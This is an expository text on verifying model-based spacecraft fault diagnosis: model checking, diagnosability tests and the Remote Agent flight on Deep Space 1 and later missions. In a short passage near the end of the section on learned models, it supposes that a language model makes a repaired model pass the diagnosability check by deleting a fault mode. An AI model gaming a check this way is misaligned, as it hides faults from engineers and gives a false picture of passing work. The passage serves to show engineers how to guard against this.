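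The model of Cassini's rotation had a known error. The usual equations predict a spacecraft's rotation from the torque its thrusters should produce, but according to Agia and colleagues, the thrust on Cassini had about 10 per cent noise. An estimator that relied on the commanded torque would gradually lose track of the spacecraft's attitude, so attitude estimators often use the rotation that gyroscopes measure. The same equations can still help detect faults, where a 10 per cent error matters less than it does for pointing a camera.

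### Translating models for a model checker

A correct diagnosis depends on a model that describes the machine correctly, a reasoning program that draws the right conclusions from the model, and sensors that provide enough information to tell the faults apart. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed different checks for each of these.

They started with the model, using model checking. A model checker searches all the states a system can reach for one that violates a stated property. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of steps that leads there. Some model checkers, such as Spin, visit states one at a time. Others, such as SMV, from Carnegie Mellon University, are symbolic and represent whole sets of states as logical formulas, usually stored as binary decision diagrams.

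Livingstone models suit SMV because both describe components that all change at the same moment. Ames and Carnegie Mellon wrote a translator that converts the model and the properties into SMV's language. A later version also converts the resulting error traces back. An engineer could state, for example, that whenever heater 1 is on, temperature 1 is high. SMV would look for a reachable state in which the heater is on and the temperature isn't high. It would find one if the model allowed for the time the heater takes to warm up, so an error trace can result from a badly stated property as well as from an error in the model.

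The translator provides ready-made properties that apply to every model. The most useful ones require that exactly one transition rule apply to each component at every step. For example, when the valve driver from the section on state estimation is in its resettable mode, "reset" switches it on, and any other command leaves it resettable. If the engineer forgot the word "other", a reset would trigger both rules, and the model would have no next state because the driver cannot be on and resettable at once. The opposite error is to leave out a rule, such as the one for a driver that is on and receives "open". A model checker can detect both kinds of error.

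Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used the translator on their model of the plant that would make rocket fuel on Mars. They checked, for instance, that the plant could reach its normal operating conditions and recover from failures. SMV took less than a minute on an early version of the model with 10¹⁷ states, and an enhanced version of SMV processed a later model with about 10⁵⁵ states in minutes. Almost any component can fail or change mode at any time, so the plant has an enormous number of possible states but can reach each of them in at most three steps. A symbolic checker handles such models well because it needs only a few steps, each covering a huge set of states.

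The engineers never had to write in SMV's language, but Pecheur reports that the developer in charge still faced a steep learning curve. An error trace lists the states that led to the violation but does not identify which part of the model is responsible.

Researchers at Ames also applied model checking to a planner's small model of an autonomous robot. They translated it by hand for three model checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi, leaving out its timing information. Pecheur reports that the checks found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took about 30.

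These checks can prove that a model is free of certain contradictions, but not that it is accurate. A model in which every valve opens on the command "close" could pass all the ready-made checks. To find the mistake, an engineer would have to write a property based on knowledge of the real valve, or compare the model with the valve.

### Searching simulated faults

Livingstone can reach a wrong diagnosis even with a correct model, because it takes shortcuts such as dropping unlikely histories. Checking for this with SMV would require a model of Livingstone's own data structures, which would be hard to build and far too large. Pecheur therefore proposed running the real program in a simulator and using only the search method from model checking.

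The result was Livingstone PathFinder, which has three parts:

- Livingstone itself, which diagnoses the simulated machine;
- a simulator, which by default is a second copy of Livingstone with the same model;
- a driver, which issues commands and injects faults from a script.

The script describes a family of scenarios. Suppose it contains three commands in a fixed order and allows at most one of ten faults, at any of the four points before, between and after the commands. That gives 41 scenarios, one without a fault and 40 with one. PathFinder runs them all. When two scenarios begin the same way, it can return to the point where they diverge instead of starting again. At each step it compares the faults in the simulator with those Livingstone reports, and it prints the sequence of events if they differ.

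*Simulation-Based Verification of a Propulsion Feed Subsystem via Livingstone PathFinder* (Lindsey and Pecheur, 2003) applies the tool to the X-34 model. The tool's advantage over checking a translated model is that every error it finds comes from the program that would actually run. However, running the real program takes much longer than exploring a formula, so engineers have to limit the search to a few kinds of scenario.

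By default, PathFinder's simulator uses the same model as Livingstone, so it has the same weakness as the asteroid simulation. If the model omits shadows, the simulator never produces one, and Livingstone passes the test. PathFinder also accepts a different model for the simulator, and the test would be better if somebody else wrote that model, preferably from measurements.

A mismatch can also occur when Livingstone has made no avoidable mistake. If a valve jams while nobody is using it, the sensor readings don't change, so no program could detect the fault from them. To separate such cases from avoidable mistakes, engineers need to know which faults the sensors can reveal.

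### Two histories with the same readings

A fault is diagnosable if the available sensors are enough to tell it from the alternatives. Cimatti and colleagues test for diagnosability by searching for a counterexample, which they call a critical pair. It consists of two possible histories that have identical commands and readings but end in conditions that the program should tell apart.

Their example has two valves. A pneumatic valve, held closed by a spring, controls the flow of propellant to an engine. When a solenoid valve is open, it lets gas push against the spring and open the pneumatic valve. The computer commands only the solenoid valve, which has no sensors. The pneumatic valve has two switches that report whether it is open or closed. Either valve can stick permanently in its current position.

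Suppose that both valves start closed, that the switches work, and that any stuck valve was already stuck before the first command. The computer sends "open" and then "close".

| Moment | No fault | Solenoid valve stuck closed | Pneumatic valve stuck closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | both closed; reading "closed" | both closed; reading "closed" | both closed; reading "closed" |
| After "open" | both open; reading "open" | both closed; reading "closed" | solenoid open, pneumatic closed; reading "closed" |
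| After "close" | both closed; reading "closed" | both closed; reading "closed" | both closed; reading "closed" |

At the start, the readings are the same in all three columns, so no program could detect either fault. After "open", the reading is "open" in a sound system and "closed" in a faulty one, so the program can detect that something is wrong. It can still do so after "close", when the current readings match again, if it has stored the earlier reading.

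But the two faulty columns have the same readings throughout. They form a critical pair. More commands would not distinguish them, because the pneumatic valve stays closed in both. The engineer would have to add a sensor. A pressure gauge between the valves would read low if the solenoid valve had stuck and high if the pneumatic valve had.

If the gauge can also fail, the critical pair returns. A stuck pneumatic valve with a gauge that wrongly reads low looks exactly like a stuck solenoid valve. The engineer might accept this, since it takes two faults at once. Cimatti and colleagues therefore let the engineer define a context, which specifies the information the program starts with and which pairs of histories matter. For example, a context could require at least one "open" command and allow only one fault in each history.

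To find critical pairs automatically, they build a "coupled twin", which consists of two copies of the plant model that must receive the same commands and produce the same readings. The components inside the copies can behave differently. For the two valves, the model checker looks for a reachable state of the twin in which

> copy 1: only the solenoid valve is stuck, and copy 2: only the pneumatic valve is stuck

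If it finds such a state, the steps leading to it are the critical pair. If the twin can't reach one, the faults are diagnosable in that context.

The proof relies on the requirement that a correct diagnosis always include the true state. If a critical pair exists, both histories produce the same observations, so the diagnosis must include both end states. If no critical pair exists, a program that lists exactly the states consistent with the commands and readings will never list both kinds together.

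The twin squares the number of states. Each valve can be open or closed, and sound or stuck, which gives 16 combinations for the two valves and 256 for the twin. A plant with 10⁵⁵ states would have 10¹¹⁰ pairs. Symbolic methods can still handle large models. *Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cavada and Pecheur, 2003) reports on a four-week visit to Ames to test whether the method was practical. Cimatti and colleagues found that a checker based on a satisfiability solver analysed large Livingstone models of space transportation systems within seconds. Such checkers usually search histories only up to a chosen length, so a search that finds no counterexample may not rule one out in longer histories.

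The test assumes an ideal program that keeps every possible history, so Livingstone may still miss a diagnosable fault if it has dropped the correct history. The test also leaves out probabilities, so a critical pair counts even if one of its histories is a million times more likely than the other. This strictness is useful during design, when adding a pressure gauge is still cheap.

### Spin and the Remote Agent's executive

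The Remote Agent's executive was ordinary software, written in Lisp, that ran several tasks at the same time. Programs like this can fail because of the order in which the tasks run. For example, one task checks whether a signal has arrived, finds that it hasn't, and goes to sleep until it does. If the signal arrives between the check and the sleep, the task may never wake up. A test will miss the error unless the signal happens to arrive at that moment, whereas a model checker tries every order.

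In about 1997, a team at Ames used Spin to check the executive's core services and found five such errors. The executive's developers considered four of them important and thought ordinary testing would have missed them. Building a model small enough for Spin took about one and a half work-months, because the team had to understand the code and then leave out most of it. The checking took less than a week (these figures are from Pecheur).

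Two years later, in May 1999, the executive deadlocked in flight on Deep Space 1. The Ames team spent the following weekend finding out whether model checking could have caught the error quickly. One group picked out suspicious sections of code. Another modelled them in Java and used the team's own translator, Java PathFinder, to convert the Java models for Spin. Understanding the Lisp code was the hardest part. After that, the team needed three hours to write a two-page Java program that reproduced the deadlock.

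The error was identical to one of the five from 1997, but in a different part of the executive. This is good evidence that model checking finds errors that extensive testing misses. It also shows that checking one part guarantees little about the rest, since the developers had corrected the error where Spin found it but the same mistake remained elsewhere. The weekend exercise was easier than a routine check would have been, because the team already knew that the executive had deadlocked.

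JPL researchers checked the Remote Agent's test results by loading about 60 message logs into a database and writing the flight rules as queries, each of which took around two minutes. They found no violations in the logs. This method took much less effort than building a Spin model and covered the whole system, but it checked only the events that had occurred in those tests.

Later researchers tried to reduce the effort of checking a model by checking its parts separately. Suppose a system consists of X and Y, and must have property P. In compositional verification, the engineer finds an assumption A such that X satisfies A, and Y satisfies P whenever A holds. These two smaller proofs establish P for the whole system. If Y changes, the engineer need only repeat the second proof. Brat and colleagues tried this on models of spacecraft docking and found that a tool could generate small assumptions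 automatically, making verification far faster than checking the full model.

### One model for planning and diagnosis

The Remote Agent had one model for its planner and another for Livingstone, and engineers had to keep the two consistent. A European project tried to avoid this work by using a single formal model for everything. FBK, an Italian research institute, developed the framework with Thales Alenia Space, and the European Space Agency funded it. Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri (2021) describe it in the ACM journal paper *A Comprehensive Approach to On-board Autonomy Verification and Validation*.

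The framework applies model-checking techniques on board the spacecraft. It uses one symbolic model of the spacecraft to generate a plan, check it, monitor its execution, diagnose faults and recover from them. For instance, if a fault makes the current plan impossible, the software can work out the new state and plan again from there. An earlier paper with the same title, by Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri (2009), explains how the framework handles quantities such as energy. Functions attached to the discrete model estimate resource use, and the software uses them when it checks a plan and while the plan runs.

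Real projects inspired two case studies, a planetary rover and an orbiting spacecraft. The 2021 article has three case studies. The developers measured reliability, availability and performance on a desktop computer and on a spacecraft simulator. According to FBK's *On Board Model Checking Autonomous Reasoning Engine Project*, they also tested the software on a LEON, a processor made for spacecraft, with the real-time operating system RTEMS. Symbolic methods can need a lot of memory, so it was worth testing whether a spacecraft computer can run such software. The tests don't show how the software would perform on a real mission with an imperfect model.

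Using a single model prevents the planner and the diagnosis program from disagreeing, but such a disagreement could have revealed a mistake. If the model overstates a battery's capacity, the software will generate a plan that uses too much energy, then check it against the same wrong figure and approve it. Monitoring compares the model with sensor readings, so it can still catch the problem, though perhaps only when the battery is nearly empty.

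### Learned and machine-written models

Some parts of a model are well suited to learning from data. Agia and colleagues point to research on learned models of solar panels' electrical behaviour and battery ageing. In the battery example, a program that updated its figure for the battery's capacity from 80 to 60 Wh would start charging in time, and the engineer could still read the number and check that it is plausible.

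Learning to model faults is more difficult. The logs of a healthy spacecraft record how valves normally behave, but they contain no examples of a valve sticking open if that has never happened. A program could learn from simulated faults, but what it learned would depend on the simulator's assumptions. For a machine built only once or twice, it seems more sensible to learn the numbers for normal behaviour from data and have engineers describe the faults.

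A model that changes in service also needs new checks. Pecheur suggested verifying the affected parts on board before the software adopts a change, but warned that little time and memory would be available for this. A limit on the permitted values might be enough for a battery's capacity. If the software learned a new transition for a valve, it would have to test again for overlapping rules, because the transition might create new critical pairs.

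The European Space Agency's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes a project to develop a general method of using whole-spacecraft simulators to test autonomous systems that contain AI models. The report notes that machine learning is very effective for specific functions but brings inherent uncertainty. Engineers can use a simulator to measure how often a learned component fails in the scenarios they choose, whereas a model checker covers every scenario its model allows.

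Engineers can avoid some errors by using programs that write other programs. AutoFilter, one of the tools that Brat and colleagues used, takes equations for a physical process and its sensors and generates the code for a Kalman filter. It also automatically certifies that the code is free of certain kinds of error, mostly programming mistakes. An engineer still has to supply the equations, so AutoFilter can produce code that correctly implements a wrong description of the spacecraft.

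A language model could also draft the description from manuals and circuit diagrams. The checks above would apply to its draft as they do to an engineer's. SMV would find overlapping rules and modes that the machine can never reach, and a coupled twin would find faults that the sensors can't separate. But if the language model missed the spring in the two-valve system and described the pneumatic valve as open at rest, the draft could still be consistent, and only a comparison with the diagram or with recorded readings would expose the error. If the language model also wrote the properties to check, it might repeat the mistake there.

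Automatic repair can also produce a model that passes the check only because a possible fault has been removed from it. Suppose a language model has to edit the two-valve model until the checker finds no critical pair. Adding a pressure gauge would work, but so would deleting "stuck closed" from the pneumatic valve's modes. After that deletion, the program would wrongly diagnose a fault in the solenoid valve whenever the pneumatic valve stuck closed. To prevent this, an engineer could lock the list of fault modes before the repair begins and review every change to the constraints.

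## The Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine. On three days in May 1999, the software planned the probe's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults that its developers had simulated. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), the probe was about 126 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel there and back. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the developers' own report, gives the fullest account of the software, the tests and the flight.

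### From a goal to a confirmed command

Instead of the usual list of timed commands, operators could give the Remote Agent goals, such as "thrust the ion engine for at most 12 hours". The software had three main parts:

- The planner and scheduler turned goals into a plan, a set of tasks that fitted together in time.
- The executive ran these tasks in parallel, broke each one down into commands and checked that the commands had the intended effect.
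- Livingstone estimated the mode of each component and recommended repairs.

Each part had its own model of the spacecraft. The planner's model covered time and resources. For example, ion thrust required the spacecraft to point in a constant direction throughout, the engine to be in standby immediately before and after, and the plan to reserve 2,416 watts. Livingstone's model covered 57 components, including 12 power switches with seven modes each.

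The other goal in the experiment was to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit. If the camera is off at the start, the software handles this goal as follows:

1. A small program called the mission manager stores the goals for the whole mission. It selects those for the next few days and passes them to the planner.
2. The planner's model requires photographs of certain asteroids. The planner gets a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and schedules a task to photograph them. The camera has to point at each asteroid, so it also schedules the necessary turns.
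3. When the task begins, the executive sends a command to the camera's power switch.
4. Livingstone registers the command and predicts that the switch's position sensor will read "on" and that current will flow.
5. If the readings match, Livingstone confirms to the executive that the camera is on. The executive then commands the photographs and keeps checking that the camera stays on.

If the readings don't match, Livingstone looks for the most likely fault and recommends a repair, such as resending the command or resetting a device. The planner leaves spare time around each task, so a quick repair doesn't disturb the plan. If every repair fails, the executive discards the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that works without the broken device.

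This second response is slow. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's processor to generate each plan in the experiment, even though the plans contained only 15 to 25 activities that the executive had to carry out. That delay is acceptable while a probe is cruising between planets, but it would make the response useless during a landing.

### A smaller role than planned

*Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, reports that NASA originally meant the Remote Agent to control the whole mission. In March 1997 the project adopted the flight software of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days during the cruise. The agent would command only the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude control software, and some power switches. Controllers or the ordinary flight software could shut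 the agent down with a single command.

The team prepared two scenarios. In the first, the agent would spend 12 hours carrying out a plan made on Earth, without using the ion engine. The second would last six days and include planning on board. But in March 1999 the project ruled out switching off the camera, because of concerns about its temperature, and limited thrusting to about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team therefore compressed the second scenario into two days.

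On 6 May another problem put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment but then cut this to one, the week of 17 May. It dropped the 12-hour scenario, which was meant to build confidence, and went straight to the two-day one.

Development cost $8 million: $500,000 for an early demonstration on a simulated spacecraft, $4.5 million for the work before the change of plan, and $3 million for the experiment itself.

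### The tests on the ground

The most realistic testbeds were slow and in heavy demand. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, the Hotbench, and therefore ran most tests on cheap, fast machines. The agent exchanged the same kinds of message with the flight software on every platform, so the team expected most results to carry over.

| Platform | What it reproduced | Formal tests |
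|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | the team's own simple simulator | 269 tests of the planner, for each of six releases |
| Babybed | the same simulator, with the probe's operating system | more than 300, for each of six releases |
| Papabed | flight processor, actual flight software, simulated hardware | 10, once |
| Hotbench | flight processor and spare flight hardware | 10, for each of two releases |
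| Deep Space 1 testbed | flight processor and spare flight hardware | 2, on the final release |

The testing took four half-time engineers six months, or about one work-year, including the time to design the tests, analyse the results and build the test tools. Each batch of tests on the fast machines took about a week and could run unattended overnight, but interpreting the results took much longer.

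Over two years, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports. The planner accounted for 233, the executive for 100 and Livingstone for 85. Livingstone was also the most stable part in the final months. Bernard and colleagues attribute this to the maturity of the method and to how little Livingstone's task had changed.

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team discovered a new set of planner problems in 1999, after the formal tests. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed. The tests had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. Compressing six days of activities into two had also removed the gaps between them, so the planner had to revise its choices more often.

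The way the team generated tests was another cause. Every pair of parameter values occurred together in some test, but testing pairs cannot reliably find a failure that depends on three values at once. One failure depended on the engine's start-up time, the time until the next opportunity for photographs, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid.

It was too late to repeat all the tests, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. A fault could require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. Using their knowledge of the model, the engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests with starting times at, near or between these moments. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for continuing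 the experiment if that happened.

From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed change, because each one could introduce new errors and would require more testing. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. It often chose to keep a known bug and adjust the scenario to avoid triggering it.

### The first run

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May, a message from the probe confirmed that the experiment had begun. As the planner worked on its first plan, the team soon noticed that it was abandoning far more partial plans than it had in a test on the Papabed testbed the day before. This happened because the file listing the asteroids to photograph differed between the probe and the testbed. The planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it produced a correct plan for that problem.

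The agent then dealt with the first simulated fault, a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. It made a new plan, turned the probe, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, controllers noticed that the agent had not switched the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger and most of the agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. After collecting diagnostic data, controllers halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of a status report. The run had lasted 29 hours, with the plan stalled for at least the last nine.

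### How the executive deadlocked

The flaw was the missed-signal error described in the previous section. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the faulty code, which runs in a loop. The programmers had tried to guard against missed signals. Each event had a counter that went up with every signal, and a task would wait only if the counter had not changed since it last looked. With two tasks, A and B, the deadlock happened like this:

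1. Task A compares the counter with the value it has stored. They match, so no new signal has arrived, and A's next step is to wait.
2. Before A begins to wait, the processor switches to task B. B sends the signal and the counter goes up, but the signal has no effect because A is not yet waiting for it.
3. B now waits for a different signal, which A sends at the end of each pass through its loop.
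4. The processor returns to A. A has already made its comparison, so it starts waiting for the signal that B has just sent.

From then on, each task waited for the other. The programmers could have prevented this by putting the comparison and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the processor must finish before it switches to another task. Bernard and colleagues identify both tasks as parts of the executive. The team that checked the executive with Spin in 1997 had suggested the same remedy for an identical error. According to Havelund and colleagues, the programmers repeated the error in the code that failed in flight, which they wrote after that check had ended.

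Livingstone did not protect against this because its model described the spacecraft's hardware, not the agent's own tasks. The last command to the engine was to thrust, and the engine was thrusting, so there was no discrepancy for Livingstone to diagnose.

In JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the developer Nicola Muscettola says the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If every run had the same chance of a deadlock, 3,000 clean runs would suggest a chance below about 0.1 per cent on each run (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the error depended on exactly when the processor switched tasks, and Havelund and colleagues point out that this varies with the operating system and whatever else is running. Most of the formal tests ran on machines whose timing differed from the probe's, and about 1,600 of the tests covered only the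 planner. The team also ran more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight system testbed, but the conditions that caused the deadlock in flight never arose there.

The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. The agent transmitted a message for every significant event, so the engineers could see at once that the executive was still running but had stopped executing the plan. This ruled out a deliberate abort or a single lost command. The engineers then retrieved more information by sending the executive simple commands from Earth. In its press release, JPL credits the Remote Agent with providing "all the clues" and presents this as a show of the agent's strength, but it was the engineers who used those clues to diagnose the problem.

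### Six more hours

The team wrote a correction and, overnight, designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the correction because it needed more testing. The project judged a second deadlock within six hours very unlikely, partly because none had occurred in ground tests. This was weak evidence, since the first deadlock had occurred on the first day in space despite the same clean tests. A stronger reason to proceed was that a second deadlock would do little harm. Controllers could stop the agent at any time, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the executive deadlocked again.

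The second run took place on Friday, 21 May. The agent handled three more simulated faults before a real problem occurred. While the ion engine was starting up, it carried out a command correctly, but the message confirming this was lost somewhere between the flight software and the agent. The agent's estimate of the engine's state was now wrong, so it stopped the start-up sequence and continued with the rest of its plan. The probe did no thrusting that day. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause when they wrote their report. The team knew that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending each value at regular intervals would have solved the problem, but the team had considered this outside the scope of the experiment.

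### Four simulated faults

In each of the four fault tests, the team simulated a fault by feeding the agent false readings consistent with it. Nothing on the spacecraft broke. Dorais, Kurien and Rajan explain in *Remote Agent Demonstration* that the agent had no information that the readings were false.

| Simulated fault | Livingstone's diagnosis | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's power switch stuck on (17 May) | the switch is stuck for good, after several failed attempts to turn it off | dropped the plan and made a new one with the camera on |
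| Electronics unit stops communicating (21 May) | the unit has failed, but a reset may restore it | reset the unit, which restored communication |
| Sensor gives a false reading (21 May) | the sensor has failed, not the device it measures | no repair reported |
| Thruster stuck off because its valve is stuck closed (21 May) | one of a particular pair of valves is stuck closed | switched to another way of controlling the probe's attitude |

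The camera fault tested all three parts of the agent, because no repair worked and the planner had to work around it. The fault was also a safety measure, because the project had forbidden the agent to switch the camera off, and a switch that appeared stuck for the whole two-day scenario prevented it from doing so.

The sensor fault required Livingstone to choose between two explanations of the same reading. Its model included failures in the switches and in the sensors that report switch position and measure current. If one reading conflicts with everything else, a single broken sensor is usually a more likely explanation than several faults at once.

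Livingstone had to diagnose the thruster fault indirectly, from the error in the probe's attitude and a simple model of how each thruster turns the probe. It inferred that one of two valves had stuck, but the evidence did not show which one. A different attitude-control mode would solve the problem in either case, so Livingstone could recommend it, in line with its rule of covering every likely state.

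These tests showed that Livingstone could diagnose faults and recommend responses on a working spacecraft while sharing a slow processor with other software. They provide much less evidence about whether its model was accurate, because the developers chose the faults in advance, rehearsed them on the ground and supplied the readings that such faults should produce. A real stuck valve might also leak, or stick only some of the time, and the readings might then fit none of the faults described in the model.

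The experiment also didn't compare Livingstone with ordinary fault rules. The probe's conventional fault protection was running as a backup. The team set the agent to react slightly sooner, and if the agent had taken too long, the conventional software would have shut it down and dealt with the fault itself. The existing rules could therefore already handle at least some of these faults.

### The claim of complete success

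Bernard and colleagues, JPL and Rayman all state that the experiment met 100 per cent of its objectives. This is accurate, but the objectives were modest. Nayak and colleagues list thirteen: five for the planner, five for the executive and three for Livingstone. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked, show that it could detect, isolate and recover from a failure, and accept corrections to its state estimate from Earth. One success was enough for each. No objective limited false alarms or wrong diagnoses, or specified how long the agent had to run without help. The total therefore did not reflect the deadlock that ended the first run or the thrusting that never took place in the second.

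The planner performed better in flight than its test record would suggest. Onboard planning had worried the spacecraft team most, but the planner coped with a list of asteroids that had not been in the final rehearsal. Working from goals also helped the team prepare the second run quickly, because they could specify a new scenario without writing out every command. The executive, however, failed when an ordinary programming error caused a deadlock. The failure shows that a sound model cannot protect a spacecraft from a mistake in the program that uses it, but it is not evidence for or against diagnosing faults from models.

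Bernard and colleagues also claim that the flight confirmed the value of simple, qualitative models, because Livingstone's model needed no changes for a year and a half. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since for most of that time the team had instructions to minimize contact with the spacecraft engineers and so had little opportunity to learn of errors in the model.

The positive evidence for Livingstone is therefore four correct diagnoses of faults that its developers had selected. The message lost on Friday was the only reported case of a real fault affecting the information Livingstone received, and it made Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state wrong. The error did no harm because the agent responded by leaving the engine alone.

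## Spacecraft since 1999

Livingstone flew again in 2004 on Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA Earth-imaging satellite. The new version, Livingstone 2, ran alongside the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), JPL software that planned and carried out the satellite's observations. Livingstone 2 tracked two imaging instruments and the data recorder and reported faults to the ground. Unlike its predecessor on Deep Space 1, it did not recommend repairs.

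### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

The project took a year and cost more than $500,000, according to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004). The cost was a small fraction of the Remote Agent's $8 million, partly because the team could reuse the diagnosis program and build on work for two earlier vehicles.

Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, report that Livingstone 2 passed 16 of 17 fault scenarios. The faults were all simulated and included an instrument cover stuck open, closed or halfway, a failed sensor, a loss of power to the cover's mechanism, and a recorder that didn't record.

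The power fault shows what a model adds to a simple alarm. The cover needs power to move, so if the supply fails, even a working cover does not respond to commands. The model includes this dependence, so Livingstone 2 diagnosed a fault in the supply, not the cover. In most scenarios it returned several candidate diagnoses, usually a failed component and a failed sensor on that component. In two scenarios, later readings ruled out one of the two initial candidates.

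The first version of Livingstone could diagnose a fault only once the whole spacecraft had settled after a command. A satellite that sends commands continually may never fully settle. On EO-1, additional software let the program diagnose one subsystem while another was still changing.

The team then left Livingstone 2 running for a total of at least 143 days, during which the satellite collected images about 15 times a day. Nothing in the program's model failed in that time, so it never had a real fault to diagnose. It did raise two false alarms:

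- An image collection overlapped with a radio contact. Livingstone 2 saw the recorder's readings change but had not received the commands that caused the change.
- The processor was fully loaded, which delayed a message. Livingstone 2 learned that the imager's motor had power about 0.3 seconds before it learned of the command to switch the power on.

In both cases the program reasoned correctly from incomplete or late information, much as it had when a message went missing on Deep Space 1. Two false alarms in roughly 2,100 image collections is a low rate for a program that only reports, but the rate would matter more if each alarm could trigger a repair.

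In their table, Hayden and colleagues place the second alarm at the end of the longest run, which lasted 55 days, but in their conclusion they describe that run as free of false positives. The timestamps in the log fall on 4 September 2005, 55 days after the run began, so the table is probably right.

### What the satellite's own monitors did

EO-1 already had conventional fault protection, and Hayden and colleagues compare it with the model-based system. Most of the conventional monitors check a single reading against fixed limits. One sends a warning if the battery charge drops below 85 per cent. If the charge is between 30 and 70 per cent, it runs a stored list of commands that switches off equipment and puts the satellite into a safe state. The monitor acts only after three violations in a row.

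A second layer of rules acts as a backup. If the battery's voltage falls below 25.2 volts, one of these rules sets the recorded charge to 50 per cent, regardless of the real charge, to trigger the first monitor if it hasn't already responded. This works, but any other software that reads the charge will then use an invented number. Hayden and colleagues warn that such links between rules are implicit and could have severe consequences if engineers manage them badly.

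The monitors also have advantages. They are easy to write and inspect, and operators can switch them off one at a time. For example, one monitor reacts when the satellite turns towards the sun with its instrument covers open. This manoeuvre is harmless in the Earth's shadow, so operators disable the monitor, turn the satellite and then re-enable the monitor.

The monitors can't identify a common cause, so when a power failure sets off many alarms at once, the operator has to work out which one matters. The monitors also can't recognise a broken sensor. Livingstone 2 can do both, but the comparison isn't like for like. The conventional rules covered the power system, whereas the Livingstone model left out power, attitude control and an instrument cooler because their behaviour is continuous.

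Livingstone 2 showed other weaknesses in use. It had to start while the satellite was idle, because it couldn't work out the initial modes from sensor readings. It waited between 8 and 40 seconds for readings. It also kept reporting a fault until somebody shut the program down, even if the component had recovered. When the planner gained seven new activities, the team made only minimal changes to the model, because it lacked the resources to develop and test a larger one. Hayden and colleagues argue that models scale better than rules, but concede that nobody had yet shown this for Livingstone 2 on a very large system.

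### The X-34 and X-37

The two earlier vehicles were the X-34, an experimental reusable launch vehicle, and the X-37, an unpiloted spaceplane. Livingstone 2 was to monitor the X-34's propellant feed system and the X-37's electric actuators, which move parts such as control surfaces. Both programmes ended in cancellation before flight. The X-34 team completed its experiment with data from a detailed simulation. (The US Air Force later flew a derivative of the X-37, the X-37B, but that was a separate programme.)

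Neither project therefore provides evidence about diagnosis in flight. However, the EO-1 team revised and used software from them, including the part that determines when readings have settled enough to pass to the model.

### MEXEC and MONSID on ASTERIA

ASTERIA was a small JPL satellite, launched in 2017 to observe planets around other stars. After its main mission, engineers used it to test new software. JPL's *Arcsecond Space Telescope Enabling Research in Astrophysics (Extended)* describes an autumn 2019 test of MEXEC, a combined planner and executive. Operators sent MEXEC a network of tasks, each with conditions that had to hold before it started, instead of a timed list of commands. The satellite observed the Moon, the asteroid Vesta, a star and New York City, and every task ran as expected.

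This was a cautious test, because the task networks reproduced what ordinary command sequences would have done. The more interesting ability, reacting to events, was tested only on a ground testbed. Outside forces gradually build up momentum in a satellite's reaction wheels, which spin to turn it. On ASTERIA, too much momentum triggered a reset, and the satellite lost its upcoming observations. In the ground test, MEXEC monitored the momentum, reduced it before it reached the limit, and rescheduled the interrupted observations. It did this four times.

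MONSID, a diagnosis program from Okean Solutions, never ran on the satellite. JPL (2019) planned the flight test for the second or third quarter of fiscal year 2020 (January to June 2020), but the satellite was lost before then.

MONSID's models use numbers instead of the coarse values in Livingstone's. Each component has forward constraints, which calculate its outputs from its inputs, and reverse constraints, which calculate its inputs from its outputs. For a reaction wheel, a forward constraint could predict the wheel's speed from the commanded torque, and a reverse constraint could calculate the torque from the measured speed. The General Diagnostic Engine worked backwards through an adder in the same way. A check fails if two values for the same quantity differ by more than a set tolerance. MONSID reports a fault only when enough recent checks have failed, so a single noisy reading doesn't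 cause an alarm.

The engineers tested it on readings that ASTERIA had recorded in orbit. Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio report in *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment* that it found several brief, previously unknown faults, including false readings from the star tracker and errors in the sensor that measures a wheel's speed. These faults were harmless but real, and neither Livingstone flight had found a real fault.

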